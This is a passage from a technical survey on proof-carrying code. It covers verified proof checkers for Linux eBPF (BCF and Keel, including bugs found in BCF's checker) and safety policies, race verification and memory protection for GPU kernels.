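Nelson and colleagues proposed a more radical design, ExoBPF, in which the Linux kernel would hold only a specification of safety and a proof checker. They chose the logic of Lean, a proof assistant used to formalize mathematics. Lean's checking algorithm is stable and well documented, and one independent checker is only 1,730 lines long. The specification again counts a program as safe if it can't get stuck. The design is close to foundational PCC because nobody has to trust special rules about types or bounds.

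ExoBPF had two ways to generate proofs. The first used an analyzer written in Lean that imitated the Linux verifier. The researchers proved once that any program the analyzer accepts is safe, so the proof for a particular program only had to show that the analyzer accepts it. The second turned the program into a Boolean formula and gave the formula to a solver. This method was more general, but its proofs were larger and slower to check.

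For the first method, the general part of the proof was 28 MB and took 7.5 seconds to check. The part specific to one example program was 8 kB and took another 1.3 seconds. Linux could check the general part once and store the result, but the remaining 1.3 seconds is still much longer than the few milliseconds that Necula and Lee's packet filters needed.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that the proofs turned out to be very large and that the project disbanded. Size may not have been the only reason, since Nelson and colleagues also listed the work of embedding a checker in Linux and maintaining proof generators in Lean. Their prototype left out the program rewriting that the real verifier does, including its defenses against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that execute instructions speculatively.

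### An 800-byte buffer

The next designs kept the Linux verifier and required a proof only where its own analysis failed. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program stores two stack traces, lists of the functions active at some moment, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. It calls a helper function that writes at most a given number of bytes and returns how many it wrote, or a negative number if it failed. The first call may write up to 800 bytes. If it succeeds and writes s bytes, a second call starts at offset s and may write up to 800 − s bytes.

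The second write can't go past the end of the buffer, because its offset, s, and its length, 800 − s, always add up to 800. Since s is between 0 and 800, the verifier computes a range of 0 to 800 for the offset and, separately, the same range for the length. It adds the two ranges, gets a result that might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. The write could reach that byte only if the offset and length were both 800, which would require s to be 800 and 0 at the same time.

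A more powerful analysis could track relations between registers, but it would make the verifier larger and slower. The alternative is to write the question down as a formula and let someone else answer it. Let o be the offset as the machine computes it. The path condition P describes what the program has already tested, and the safety condition C is what the verifier couldn't establish:

```
P:  0 ≤ s ≤ 800
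C:  o + (800 − s) ≤ 800
```

The verifier builds the formula P ∧ ¬C, which Cai and colleagues call the refinement condition. It is true when the program takes this path and the check fails. If no values make it true, the write is safe. An SMT solver can search for such values or prove that none exist. Here the solver cvc5 returns a certificate with a 33-step proof, 852 bytes long.

| Steps | What they establish |
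|---|---|
| 3–22 | o equals s |
| 1, 2, 23, 24 | the end of the write, o + (800 − s), equals 800 |
| 0, 25–29 | so "the end is greater than 800" is false |
| 30–32 | P ∧ ¬C includes "the end is greater than 800", which is a contradiction |

Twenty of the steps prove that o equals s, which looks trivial. But eBPF computes addresses in 64 bits and the check uses 32, so o is s widened to 64 bits, added to zero and cut back to 32, and the proof has to undo each conversion. Step 1 cancels s and −s in s + (800 − s), which is the simplification the verifier missed. This is valid even in arithmetic that wraps around.

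### On demand, at compile time, or from annotations

*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a patch series for Linux, proposed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which produces such proofs on demand. When a check fails, the verifier traces back to the instructions that affect the relevant register and replays them symbolically, recording each computation exactly instead of approximating it. It then builds the refinement condition, saves its state and passes the condition to a program that runs cvc5 outside the operating-system kernel. If cvc5 finds a proof, Linux checks it and the verifier continues with the tighter bound. Linux doesn't have to trust the solver, which is useful because Sun puts such solvers at more than 500,000 lines of code.

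BCF got 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted. Sun had compiled many of them from the same source code with different compiler settings, starting with 1,588 files and removing duplicates. Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of eBPF, remarked that many of the failures were similar and asked which gaps in the verifier went beyond the three patterns Sun had described. The question matters because a few small improvements to the verifier might fix a few common patterns with less work than a proof system would take. Sun answered with further cases. In one, a program checks that a copy of a register is at most 499, then masks the original with 511 and uses it as an offset into a 501-byte value. The verifier no longer tracks that the copy and the original are linked, so it treats 511 as a possible offset.

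Proof-Carrying BPF (Cai and Nagarakatte, 2026) generates the certificates at compile time. Cai and colleagues describe a compiler that runs a copy of the verifier's analysis, calls cvc5 wherever that analysis fails, and stores all the certificates in the program file. This is closer to Necula and Lee's original scheme, and the machine that loads the program doesn't need a solver. However, the copy must predict where the real verifier will fail. If the two diverge as Linux changes, a safe program could lack a certificate it needs and Linux would reject it, which is inconvenient but not a security problem. BCF avoids the prediction because it uses the running verifier to find where certificates are needed.

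*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the programmer. It describes a verifier for annotated C programs, a compiler that carries the annotations down to bytecode, and a small proof checker for the result. The annotations can express properties that no automatic analysis would infer, so the method can in principle cover more programs. However, someone has to write them, and many eBPF developers have no training in formal verification.

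Two other projects revive the ideas of the 1990s more directly. Hamza, Zavalia and colleagues (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, infer types outside the operating-system kernel and leave the trusted code only to check them, much as typed assembly language did. Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has an early prototype whose certificates supply loop invariants for the checker to confirm, as in Necula's list example. The prototype so far handles only a subset of eBPF programs.

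Linux does not appear to have merged any of these systems. Sun posted BCF in November 2025 as a request for comments, and Starovoitov (2025) began his reply, "This is not a review yet." A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to add BCF's patches to Linux themselves to test it. Signature support has progressed further. In July 2026 a maintainer added the patch series *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026) to the eBPF development branch, although the verifier still has to do the same work on signed programs.

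### Thirteen bugs in a small checker

BCF's proof checker has about 5,000 lines of C. Sun argued that it is much simpler than the verifier because it reads a proof once, from start to finish, and its 50 rules are independent. A developer can understand or add one rule without thinking about the others, but an error in a single rule can make the checker accept an invalid proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while building Keel, a replacement that has itself been proved correct.

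The simplest bug was that the checker didn't check some steps. One type of step asserts that two expressions are equal because they simplify to the same polynomial. BCF's checker logged a warning and accepted any such equation, including y + 1 = y. It also accepted any equation that cited entry 0 of its table of rewrite rules, which is the entry cvc5 cites when a rule is missing from the table. The warnings suggest that the checks were unfinished rather than overlooked, but these steps were common, making up 7.2% of the steps that Linux processed in BCF's own evaluation. They include step 1 of the buffer example, which cancels s and −s. BCF reached the right answer there because cvc5 had supplied a valid proof.

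Another bug was in rewrite rule 73, which simplifies a comparison between two products with a common factor a. In ordinary arithmetic, y·a < x·a exactly when three things hold:

- y and x are different
- a is not zero
- "y < x" and "a > 0" are both true or both false

This is correct for integers, but a processor computes products in a fixed number of bits. Suppose the numbers are signed 8-bit values, which run from −128 to 127, with y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2. The product 64 × 2 should be 128, but it wraps around to −128. The left side of the rule becomes −128 < 0, which is true. The right side should also be true, but 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true, so the third condition fails and the right side is false.

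A certificate that starts from a false equation between constants can reach a contradiction in a few valid steps, without using the formula it is supposed to refute. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate of this kind that works against every refinement condition. BCF's checker accepted it as a refutation of "r0 > 100", which is true when r0 is 200. An attacker could attach it to a program with a dangerous memory access, and the verifier would conclude that the access was safe.

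They also tested forged certificates in Linux itself, using a similar bug in a rule that joins two constants. BCF's version of Linux loaded both test programs. Both were examples from BCF's own collection, so the test showed that this version accepts a worthless proof, but it did not include an attack. Sun's patches also restrict BCF to privileged users, which would limit who could attempt one.

Some of the bugs let an attacker use a certificate to attack the checker directly. One rule searches nested expressions and tracks its position in a 64-entry array, but the code checks against a limit of 128. An expression nested 65 levels deep makes the rule write past the end of the array, overwriting adjacent operating-system kernel data, including the function's return address. A common compiler protection detects the damage and halts the machine. Without it, the processor would jump to an address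 chosen by whoever wrote the certificate.

Sun had tested the checker on certificates of up to 8.4 MB with tools that detect memory errors, and had found none. But those certificates came from cvc5, which would not normally produce absurdly nested expressions or false equations. Such certificates can show that a checker accepts valid proofs, but they don't test whether it rejects invalid ones, which its security depends on.

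The list of bugs also helps in deciding which rules to include. According to Sun, two rules would be enough in theory. Bit-blasting replaces arithmetic with logic about individual bits, and resolution combines "A or B" with "not A or D" to get "B or D". The remaining rules keep proofs short. No bug affected resolution, and the only one involving bit-blasting was in the code that logs an error. Nearly all the problems were in rules that BCF included for convenience, which is a reason either to include fewer rules and accept longer proofs, or to prove each rule correct.

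### What Keel proves

Cai and colleagues chose to prove the rules. They wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, then showed that every conclusion it reaches follows from the refinement condition and that each of the 50 rules preserves this property. If the last conclusion is "false", the refinement condition implies something impossible, so no values can satisfy it. They found the bug in rule 73 when its proof failed. Keel's version of that rule requires enough bits for the exact products.

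Each of the 164 rewrite rules in the table has its own proof. The checker treats the table as data, so a developer can add a rule without changing or re-verifying the rest. As a trial, Cai and colleagues added 13 rules in 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function.

Linux needs C code that allocates memory and handles failed allocations, so a correct mathematical function isn't enough. The researchers wrote that code in EmbC, a small subset of C that they defined inside Lean. They proved that whenever the C version accepts a certificate, the mathematical version does too. They also proved that the C version never reads or writes outside its memory and that it frees everything it allocates, however Linux responds to its requests.

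### Limits on checking work

An attacker who can't forge a proof may still try to make the checker run out of time or memory. Certificates store repeated expressions only once, so a short file can describe a huge formula. If each line defines an expression as the sum of two copies of the one before it, then after 40 lines the fully expanded expression contains about a trillion copies of the first one, and a poorly written checker might visit them all.

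Sun's patch *Add bcf_checker top-level workflow* (2025) limits proofs to 8 MB, but a size limit alone doesn't bound the work of checking them. Keel gives each certificate a budget of 32 units of work per byte of input, plus 2^20 units, or about 1.08 million units for 1,000 bytes. It subtracts from the budget before every loop or search whose length depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if too little remains. A second budget limits memory. These budgets can cause Keel to reject a safe program but not to accept an unsafe one.

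Cai and colleagues proved that these budgets cover every part of the checker, so time and memory grow at most in proportion to the input. The proved bound on time is extremely loose, allowing about two million times more steps per byte than any test certificate took. In practice, the budgets rather than this bound limit the checker, and no test certificate used much more than a third of its budget.

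### The price of a verified checker

The extra guarantees cost Linux very little at run time.

| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C, including the rewrite table | 5,535 | 6,616 |
| Compiled size | 40.3 KiB | 35.9 KiB |
| Time for the fastest 98.6% of certificates | 12–13 µs | 12–13 µs |
| Median time for the slowest 1.4% | 110 µs | 55 µs |
| Peak memory, median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |
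| Peak memory, largest certificate | 8.48 MB | 9.54 MB |

Keel is 1.3 times as fast in total as BCF's checker, even though it also checks the steps that BCF's checker skips. It stores each expression once, so it can tell whether two expressions are equal by comparing two integers, while BCF's checker compares them piece by piece. Users would hardly notice the difference, because cvc5 and the verifier take almost all the time needed to load a program. Both versions of Linux accepted the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files and rejected the other 362.

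Most of the effort went into the proofs. The Lean checker and its soundness proof come to 20,290 lines. The proof that the C code matches the Lean checker takes another 52,398 lines, and the proof about time and memory takes 12,863. Together, these last two proofs are about ten times as long as the C code. A computer can recheck everything in under six minutes.

AI tools did much of this work. Cai and colleagues set the goals, designed Keel and decided which theorems to prove. Under their direction, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped develop the checker, the C code and the proofs. The tools also looked for bugs by comparing BCF's code with Keel's specification. Lean checks every proof, so the researchers don't have to trust the AI tools to get the proofs right. The tools have the same role as the untrusted code producer in Necula and Lee's work.

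However, Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the real world. Keel's guarantees depend on its models of bit arithmetic, EmbC and the Linux functions it calls, on the C compiler, and on a 268-line program that prints the EmbC code as ordinary C. They also depend on the Linux verifier, which builds the refinement condition. If the verifier builds the wrong condition, Keel will still accept a valid proof of it.

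AI tools also helped write EmbC and the printer, where a mistake could survive every proof. Cai and colleagues reduced this risk by proving that EmbC agrees with an established formal definition of C. They also tested the compiled program, which matched the EmbC model on all 1,891 of BCF's stand-alone certificates and in 16,770 runs with deliberately failed memory allocations. A further 64 million mutated certificates produced no crash, hang or memory leak in Keel.

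## A safety policy for a GPU kernel

Necula and Lee's precondition described one processor calling one routine. Many threads run a GPU kernel at the same time, so its safety policy also has to specify the number of threads and limit what they may do to each other's data.

The policy below is for adding two 1,000-element vectors with 4 blocks of 256 threads. It is a hypothetical example in Necula and Lee's notation. A and B are the input addresses, C is the output address, n is the length of each vector, and each element takes four bytes.

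```
The consumer guarantees, at every launch:
  n = 1000
  there are 4 blocks of 256 threads, in one dimension
  rd(A + 4i), rd(B + 4i) and wr(C + 4i), for every i with 0 ≤ i < n
  the vector at C shares no memory with those at A and B
  nothing else writes to the three vectors during the launch

The code must guarantee:
  every load is from an address with rd, every store to one with wr
  no two threads race
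  every thread that a barrier waits for reaches that barrier
  every thread stops within 100 instructions
  the code uses no shared memory
```

The upper half is the precondition, which the host program must ensure. A and B may overlap because the threads only read them. The first line of the lower half is the same requirement Necula and Lee had, while the lines about races and barriers are new.

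### Why the last 24 threads need a guard

Let b be a thread's block number, from 0 to 3, and t its number within the block, from 0 to 255. The thread works on element i = 256b + t. If i < n, it loads element i of both inputs and stores the sum in element i of the output. The memory part of the safety predicate, for all b and t, is:

```
0 ≤ b < 4 ∧ 0 ≤ t < 256 ∧ 256b + t < n
  ⇒ rd(A + 4(256b + t)) ∧ rd(B + 4(256b + t)) ∧ wr(C + 4(256b + t))
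```

The proof is short. Neither b nor t is negative, so i isn't negative either. The guard ensures i < n, so the precondition gives all three permissions.

Without the guard, the proof would have to derive i < 1,000 from the launch dimensions alone. Blocks 0, 1 and 2 cover elements 0 to 767, which are all in bounds. In block 3, 768 + t is less than 1,000 only if t is less than 232. The other 24 threads, 232 to 255, would access elements 1,000 to 1,023, which the precondition does not permit.

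A test could easily miss this bug. NVIDIA's allocator aligns the start of every allocation to at least 256 bytes (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025, *GPUArmor*). A separately allocated 4,000-byte vector therefore has at least 96 unused bytes after it, the size of the 24 extra elements. But if the host program packs its vectors end to end in a single allocation, the extra threads overwrite the start of whatever follows C.

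### Why no two threads write the same element

Suppose thread t of block b and thread t′ of block b′ write the same element. Then 256b + t = 256b′ + t′, which rearranges to

```
256(b − b′) = t′ − t
```

The left side is a multiple of 256. The right side lies between −255 and 255, and the only multiple of 256 in that range is 0. So b = b′ and t = t′, and the two threads are the same thread.

That rules out two writes to one element. No write can race with another thread's read either, because the threads read only A and B and write only C, which shares no memory with A or B. If C started one element after A, thread 5 would write the element that thread 6 reads, and the two could race. But there would be no race if C were the same array as A, because only thread i would touch element i. The policy is therefore stricter than necessary, and a consumer who wants to allow in-place addition could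 relax it.

The proof also depends on the launch shape. If the code hard-coded a block size of 256 and the host program launched blocks of 512 threads, thread 256 of block 0 and thread 0 of block 1 would both write element 256.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes contracts of this kind for generated GPU kernels, and a program verifier called VerCors checks the code against them. In VerCors, a thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction above zero to read it, and the permissions for one location never add up to more than 1. Two threads therefore can't both have permission to write C[5], and no thread can read it while another has permission to write it. The system established memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of the kernels in KernelBench's first level.

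Whether a kernel has a race can depend on its launch dimensions. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a GPU kernel, written by GPT-4.1, that processes elements in groups of four and leaves up to three over at the end. They report that several blocks can write the same leftover element, a race that repeated tests did not detect. In the code as printed, block b starts at the leftover element whose index is b times the block size. With at most three leftovers, two blocks can write the same one only if each block has one or two threads. So the kernel has a race under a policy that allows any block size, but not under one that fixes it at 256.

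In their system the language model also writes the precondition, which is risky because any code is safe under a precondition that can never be true. The researchers therefore had to check that the contracts weren't trivially impossible to satisfy. In PCC the consumer writes the precondition, so a producer can't weaken the policy this way.

### When a 32-bit index overflows

These proofs use ordinary integers, but GPU code often computes an index in 32 bits. The GPT-4.1 program stores its index as a signed 32-bit number and compares it with a 64-bit length.

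Suppose the vector addition does the same with n at 3 billion and enough blocks to cover the vectors. Each vector takes 12 GB, so all three fit on an 80 GB GPU. Block 2^23 should start at element 2^31, but the largest signed 32-bit number is 2^31 − 1, so the index wraps around to −2^31. The guard passes because −2^31 is less than 3 billion, and the thread writes to an address about 8.6 GB before the start of C. The bounds proof fails at the step that i isn't negative, which seemed too obvious to state.

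An unsigned index instead wraps around to 0 at 2^32, so when n is 5 billion, block 2^24 starts again at element 0. The first threads of blocks 0 and 2^24 both write C[0], which is a race, and no thread writes the elements from 2^32 on. In 32-bit arithmetic, equal indices imply only that 256(b − b′) and t′ − t differ by a multiple of 2^32, which is also true when t = t′ and the blocks are 2^24 apart.

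The producer can fix both problems by computing the index in 64 bits, or the consumer can promise at most 2^23 blocks, which keeps every index below 2^31. The four blocks promised in the example are well within that limit. The byte offset 4i can also overflow 32 bits, since it reaches 2^32 when i is 2^30. A proof checker that models machine arithmetic would force the producer to account for these overflows, as Necula and Lee's checker did with the 64-bit value in r0.

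### Barriers and stopping

Vector addition trivially meets the rest of the policy because it has no barriers, loops or shared memory and needs far fewer than 100 instructions. For other GPU kernels, even defining the barrier rule takes some care.

Betts, Chong and colleagues (2014), in *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels*, found that vendors' documentation was unclear about barriers inside loops. They wrote a four-thread test program with a barrier in the inner of two nested loops. Thread 0 runs the outer loop four times with one inner iteration each time, while the other threads run it once with four inner iterations. Every thread reaches the barrier four times, so the program looks valid under CUDA's rules. Yet its array ended up with different contents on each of the four processors they tried: GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and ARM, and an Intel CPU.

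Their own rule treats a whole block as if its threads ran in lockstep. At each barrier, either all of the block's threads must be active or none. This is the strictest case, so code that obeys the rule is also safe on hardware with smaller warps. For races, they instead assume that threads may run in any order between barriers. Newer GPUs also have barriers that wait for only some of a block's threads, or for asynchronous copies, and those need more detailed rules.

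Web browsers already enforce a barrier rule on untrusted code. Web pages supply GPU programs in WebGPU's shading language, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that the language's specification requires an analysis that rejects any program whose threads might diverge at a barrier. Donaldson's group modeled the analysis formally and found that it accepted some bad programs and rejected some good ones. The specification now includes all of the group's changes.

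A limit on instructions also guarantees that the code stops. If there is a loop, the producer has to show that some quantity, such as the number of matrix pieces still to process, shrinks on every pass. Stopping matters more on a GPU than on a CPU. According to *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a runaway loop can halt the entire device because GPUs lack the isolation and recovery points that would contain it.

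### From 1,024 threads to two

The race proof for vector addition took two arbitrary threads, assumed only that they were different, and showed that they didn't conflict. This one argument covers all 523,776 pairs of threads in a launch of 1,024. GPUVerify, a tool that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft began in 2011, applies the same idea automatically.

GPUVerify turns the GPU kernel into a sequential program that runs two threads side by side, with their block and thread numbers left as unknowns. The program logs which locations each thread has accessed since the last barrier. An assertion fails if one thread accesses a location that the other has logged and at least one of the two accesses is a write. A second assertion fails if one thread reaches a barrier while the other is inactive. The tool generates verification conditions for this program, much as Necula and Lee's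 generator did, and passes them to an SMT solver.

The sequential program follows only one order of execution, which is enough if threads synchronize only through barriers. Between two barriers, threads that don't race can't affect each other, so their order doesn't matter. If they do race, the conflict appears in the logs whichever order the threads run in. This argument doesn't hold for atomic operations, which let threads update the same location safely, because their results can legitimately depend on the order.

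The missing threads also write to memory, so GPUVerify allows for anything they might have written. Under its adversarial abstraction, every read from memory that threads share may return any value. Under its equality abstraction, that memory may contain anything after a barrier, but both threads read the same contents.

Betts and colleagues proved that either abstraction is safe to use. If the full GPU kernel has an error, some run of it ends in a race or a divergent barrier caused by two threads. Deleting all the other threads from that run, and choosing the arbitrary values to match what they wrote, leaves a run of the two-thread program that ends in the same error. So if no run of the two-thread program has an error, the full GPU kernel has none.

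They did this proof by hand. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the definitions and outline the argument, but found a complete machine-checked proof harder than they had expected. A consumer who built PCC on the reduction would have to trust the theorem or have someone finish the machine-checked proof. The theorem also doesn't cover termination, since a kernel that loops forever never reaches an error.

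#### False alarms

Allowing for arbitrary values makes the analysis too pessimistic for some GPU kernels. Suppose the threads copy the nonzero elements of a vector into consecutive positions. They first count how many nonzero elements come before each one, and each thread then uses its count as the position to write to. No two of these counts are the same, so there is no race. But GPUVerify treats the counts as arbitrary numbers after the barrier, so it reports a race. In *Barrier Invariants*, Chong, Donaldson and colleagues proposed letting programmers state the missing fact about shared data at the barrier, but the programmers have to write it by hand.

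Betts and colleagues give another case, in which thread 0 loops forever and the code after the loop makes every thread write to location 42. In their lockstep model, no thread gets past the loop, so there is no race. If the two chosen threads are 1 and 2, however, the loop ends immediately and both write to location 42.

*Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2016) reports that weak loop invariants are the most common cause of false alarms. GPUVerify guesses many possible invariants from patterns in the code, then repeatedly discards those it can't prove until it can prove all the rest together. Of 383 GPU programs with loops, 253 needed invariants, and the guesses helped to verify 231 of those, though the researchers had developed the guessing rules on these same programs. In an earlier test, the tool automatically verified 49 of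 70 kernels that the team hadn't seen before.

Donaldson, who worked on GPUVerify, concludes that unpredictability limited the tool more than program size did. When GPUVerify failed to find an invariant, it gave the user a report that looked just like the report of a real race. Changing solvers could also dramatically change its speed. Under PCC, the producer would deal with these problems.

*Provable GPU Data-Races in Static Race Detection* (2022) extends another race checker, Faial, to identify kernels for which its alarms are certain to be real. *GPUMC* (2025) presents a model checker that accounts for GPU memory operations taking effect out of order. It checks one fixed launch at a time, so finding no errors with 8 threads wouldn't rule them out with 1,024.

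### gpu_ext: checked programs inside GPU kernels

Zheng and colleagues have applied the Linux verifier's approach to the GPU. Their system, gpu_ext, described in December 2025, lets administrators attach small eBPF programs to the GPU driver and to running GPU kernels. These programs can measure what a GPU kernel is doing, fetch data early or influence how work is scheduled, without changes to the application.

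When an administrator loads a program for the GPU, Linux's verifier checks it first. A second pass then applies additional rules for the GPU, separating values that are the same for all 32 threads of a warp, such as the identifier of a memory region, from values that can vary, such as the address each thread is accessing. A program may compute with varying values, but its branch conditions, loop bounds and the keys it uses to update stored tables must be the same across the warp.

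Without this rule, the threads of a warp could take different paths through the added code. The hardware would run those paths one after another, and threads waiting for each other could deadlock. A program that bases a decision on values that vary between threads must combine them first, for example by counting how many of the 32 threads meet some condition. One thread then runs the decision code for the whole warp and broadcasts the result. The pass also bans GPU-wide barriers and some atomic operations, and it limits the number of instructions, helper calls and memory operations at each point where a program can attach.

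These rules suit short additions to a GPU kernel, but most GPU kernels couldn't follow them. Even the guard i < n in vector addition would be illegal, because i differs between the threads of a warp.

gpu_ext is load-time analysis, not PCC. No proof comes with the program, and the receiving machine does all the reasoning. If the analysis can't establish that a harmless branch agrees across the warp, the author can only rewrite the program. A certificate might help there, as BCF's certificates do when Linux's analysis of a memory access is too weak, but gpu_ext has no way to accept one.

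The threat model is also weaker than PCC's, which allows for a hostile code producer. Zheng and colleagues trust the administrators who load programs and assume that the code may be buggy or misconfigured. Their trusted computing base includes the operating-system kernel, the gpu_ext module, the GPU compiler, and the driver and firmware. gpu_ext checks a program in eBPF form and then translates it to PTX, so an error in the translation could undo the guarantee. It checks only the added program, not the GPU kernel it runs inside.

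Three monitoring tools built on gpu_ext slowed a language model's prompt processing by 3% to 14%, while equivalent tools built on NVBit, which inserts unchecked code into GPU programs, slowed it by 85% to 93%.

### What GPUs already protect

An application on an NVIDIA GPU normally runs in its own context, which has its own page table, so it can't access the memory of an application in another context. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is inconvenient for cloud providers because contexts take turns on the GPU, and a single application often leaves much of it idle. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several applications at once with memory protection between them, but when one made an illegal access in the paper's tests, the others crashed too. Multi-Instance GPU avoids this by dividing the hardware into isolated parts, which can't be resized without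 resetting the GPU.

Page tables don't stop an application from corrupting its own data. The hardware allows a write that overshoots one of the application's vectors and lands in another. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 small programs that each contain one memory error or race. On an unprotected GPU, 134 of the errors had the intended effect, such as corrupting a neighbouring value.

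NVIDIA's debugging tools missed most of the errors in the tests. The memory checker caught 18 of 144. It detected an overflow that crossed a gap of freed memory, but generally missed one that ran directly into another live allocation. The race checker found both races in shared memory but none of the three in global memory, the GPU's main memory, where a race in the vector addition would occur. The tests deliberately include many unusual cases, so these rates aren't an estimate of how often the tools would miss ordinary bugs.

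Other systems insert checks that run with the program. Guardian gives each application a region of GPU memory whose size is a power of two, and adds two bitwise instructions to every load and store in the application's PTX. With a region of 2^30 bytes, the instructions can keep the low 30 bits of an address and replace the rest with the region's high bits. A stray address wraps around into the region, so the application can damage only its own data. Guardian doesn't check each array separately, so it wouldn't detect a missing guard in vector addition.

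A finer method looks up the start and size of the allocation behind each pointer, carries them along as the pointer changes, and checks every access against them. cuCatch does this in software alone. The 2026 version of *GPUArmor* reports how much extra GPU hardware speeds up the method. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures another set of software checks on 44 programs, including two LLaMA language models.

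| System | What it confines an access to | Extra hardware | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | the application's region | no | 9% |
| CuSafe | an allocation | no | 13% |
| cuCatch | an allocation | no | nearly 36% |
| GPUArmor | an allocation | yes | 8% |

The systems were not all measured on the same programs, so small differences between the rows mean little. Guardian's 9% was measured on the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch, against a baseline of unprotected applications run in turn.

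### What a proof would add

A proof would make these checks unnecessary for the code it covers. The consumer would still have to confirm the precondition at each launch. It would compare the launch dimensions with the policy, and the vectors' addresses and lengths with its record of allocations. For vector addition, this takes a few comparisons per launch, whereas inserted checks would examine 3,000 loads and stores.

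The time saved would be modest, though. Ibn Ziad and colleagues found that global memory accesses made up only about 6% of the instructions in their workloads, and a GPU can often hide the delay of a check by switching to another warp. Speed alone would hardly justify the work of producing proofs for most GPU kernels, since Guardian and CuSafe add about a tenth to the running time and need no proofs.

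The better reason to prove the whole policy instead of relying on bounds checks is that a proof covers more errors. Bounds checks don't detect two threads writing to the same permitted element, a barrier that some threads never reach, or a loop that never ends. A proof of the whole policy rules out all three for every input and schedule the policy allows. Failures also appear earlier, since a failed proof keeps the GPU kernel from starting, while a failed check may stop a training job that has been running for days.

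A consumer would still need page tables. A proof about one GPU kernel protects other data from that kernel, but it doesn't protect the kernel's own data from unproved code in the same context. A consumer could run unproved code in a separate context, or fence its memory accesses as Guardian does. A producer could also combine fences with a proof, as Necula and Lee did for their packet filters.

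## Proving synchronization when GPU operations overlap

GPUVerify checks which memory accesses can happen between one barrier and the next. This works only if every access a thread starts before a barrier is finished when the thread reaches that barrier. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a thread can start a copy or a matrix multiplication and go on to its next instructions while other hardware does the work. The operation may still be running when the thread reaches an ordinary barrier.

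*When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) describes the Tensor Memory Accelerator, the hardware that makes these copies. Each multiprocessor has one. When a single thread issues one instruction, the accelerator moves a whole piece of a matrix from global memory into shared memory. Tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices, can also work in the background.

Programmers give different warps different jobs to keep both kinds of hardware busy. A producer warp loads the next pieces of the matrices while a consumer warp multiplies the current ones. Much of this overlap would disappear if every thread had to stop at the same barriers, so the warps need to exchange more specific signals, such as "the data has arrived" and "the buffer is free".

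### A producer and a consumer share one buffer

SentryWard, which Wu and colleagues presented in November 2026, verifies GPU kernels of this kind. Their running example uses one block of 128 threads to multiply a matrix A with 128 rows by a matrix B with 128 columns. Shared memory holds one piece of A and one piece of B, each with 128 × 64 = 8,192 elements. Thread 0, in warp 0, is the producer, and thread 32, in warp 1, is the consumer.

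1. The producer waits until the buffer is free, which it already is the first time.
2. The producer starts two copies, one for each piece.
3. When both copies have finished, the consumer starts a multiplication on the tensor cores.
4. When the tensor cores have finished with the buffer, the producer starts the next two copies.
5. After the last multiplication, all 128 threads write the result to global memory.

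A barrier called full controls step 3, one called empty controls step 4, and one called done controls step 5.

Both threads and background operations can update an asynchronous barrier, which PTX calls an mbarrier. Each barrier has two counters, one for the arrivals still to come and one for data that a thread has announced but the hardware hasn't yet delivered. PTX counts the data in bytes, but the example uses elements for simplicity. When both counters reach zero, the barrier's current phase completes and the counters reset for the next phase, all in one indivisible step. Any thread waiting for the completed phase can then continue.

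In the correct program, the full barrier goes through these states:

| Update | Arrivals pending | Elements pending |
|---|---|---|
| start of the phase | 1 | 0 |
| the producer arrives and announces both pieces | 0 | 16,384 |
| one copy finishes | 0 | 8,192 |
| the other copy finishes, completing the phase | 0, reset to 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the producer announces and starts the copy of A, then announces and starts the copy of B. The following can happen:

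| Event | Arrivals pending | Elements pending |
|---|---|---|
| start of the phase | 1 | 0 |
| the producer arrives and announces A's piece | 0 | 8,192 |
| the copy of A finishes, completing the phase | 0, reset to 1 | 0 |
| the consumer multiplies, but B's piece isn't there | 1 | 0 |
| the producer announces B's piece | 1 | 8,192 |
| the copy of B finishes | 1 | 0 |

The phase completes too early because, for a moment, all the data announced so far has arrived. If the producer announces B before the copy of A finishes, the program works. A test would normally show this outcome, since a transfer has about 170 clock cycles of overhead before it begins, according to *When and Why to Use TMA*. One fix is to delay the producer's arrival until the second announcement, so that the first counter stays above zero until then.

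A different bug appears if the programmer forgets the wait on the done barrier in step 5. All the phases still complete correctly, but the threads no longer wait for the last one:

| A schedule that gives the wrong answer | A schedule that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| the consumer starts the last multiplication | the consumer starts the last multiplication |
| a thread reads the result | the tensor cores write the result |
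| the tensor cores write the result | the done barrier completes |
| the done barrier completes | a thread reads the result |

Even thread 32, which started the multiplication, can read the result too early. In ordinary code, a thread's own instructions can't race with one another, but here the write happens in the background.

### From one execution to all of them

There are too many schedules to check one at a time. *Verification of Producer-Consumer Synchronization in GPU Programs* (Sharma, Bauer and Aiken, 2015) avoids having to do so for an older type of barrier, the named barrier, which lets chosen groups of warps signal one another. Its tool, WEFT, checks whether a GPU kernel is well-synchronized, meaning that each barrier operation falls in the same phase under every schedule. If it is, the barriers order events the same way in every schedule, and a single graph can describe that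 order.

The counter of a named barrier only goes down during a phase, so it can't reach zero until every expected arrival has happened. It is therefore enough to show that the operations of each phase come before those of the next. The second counter of an asynchronous barrier goes up as well as down, so it can reach zero early. The program that announces its copies separately has a bug but would still pass WEFT's check on the order of phases.

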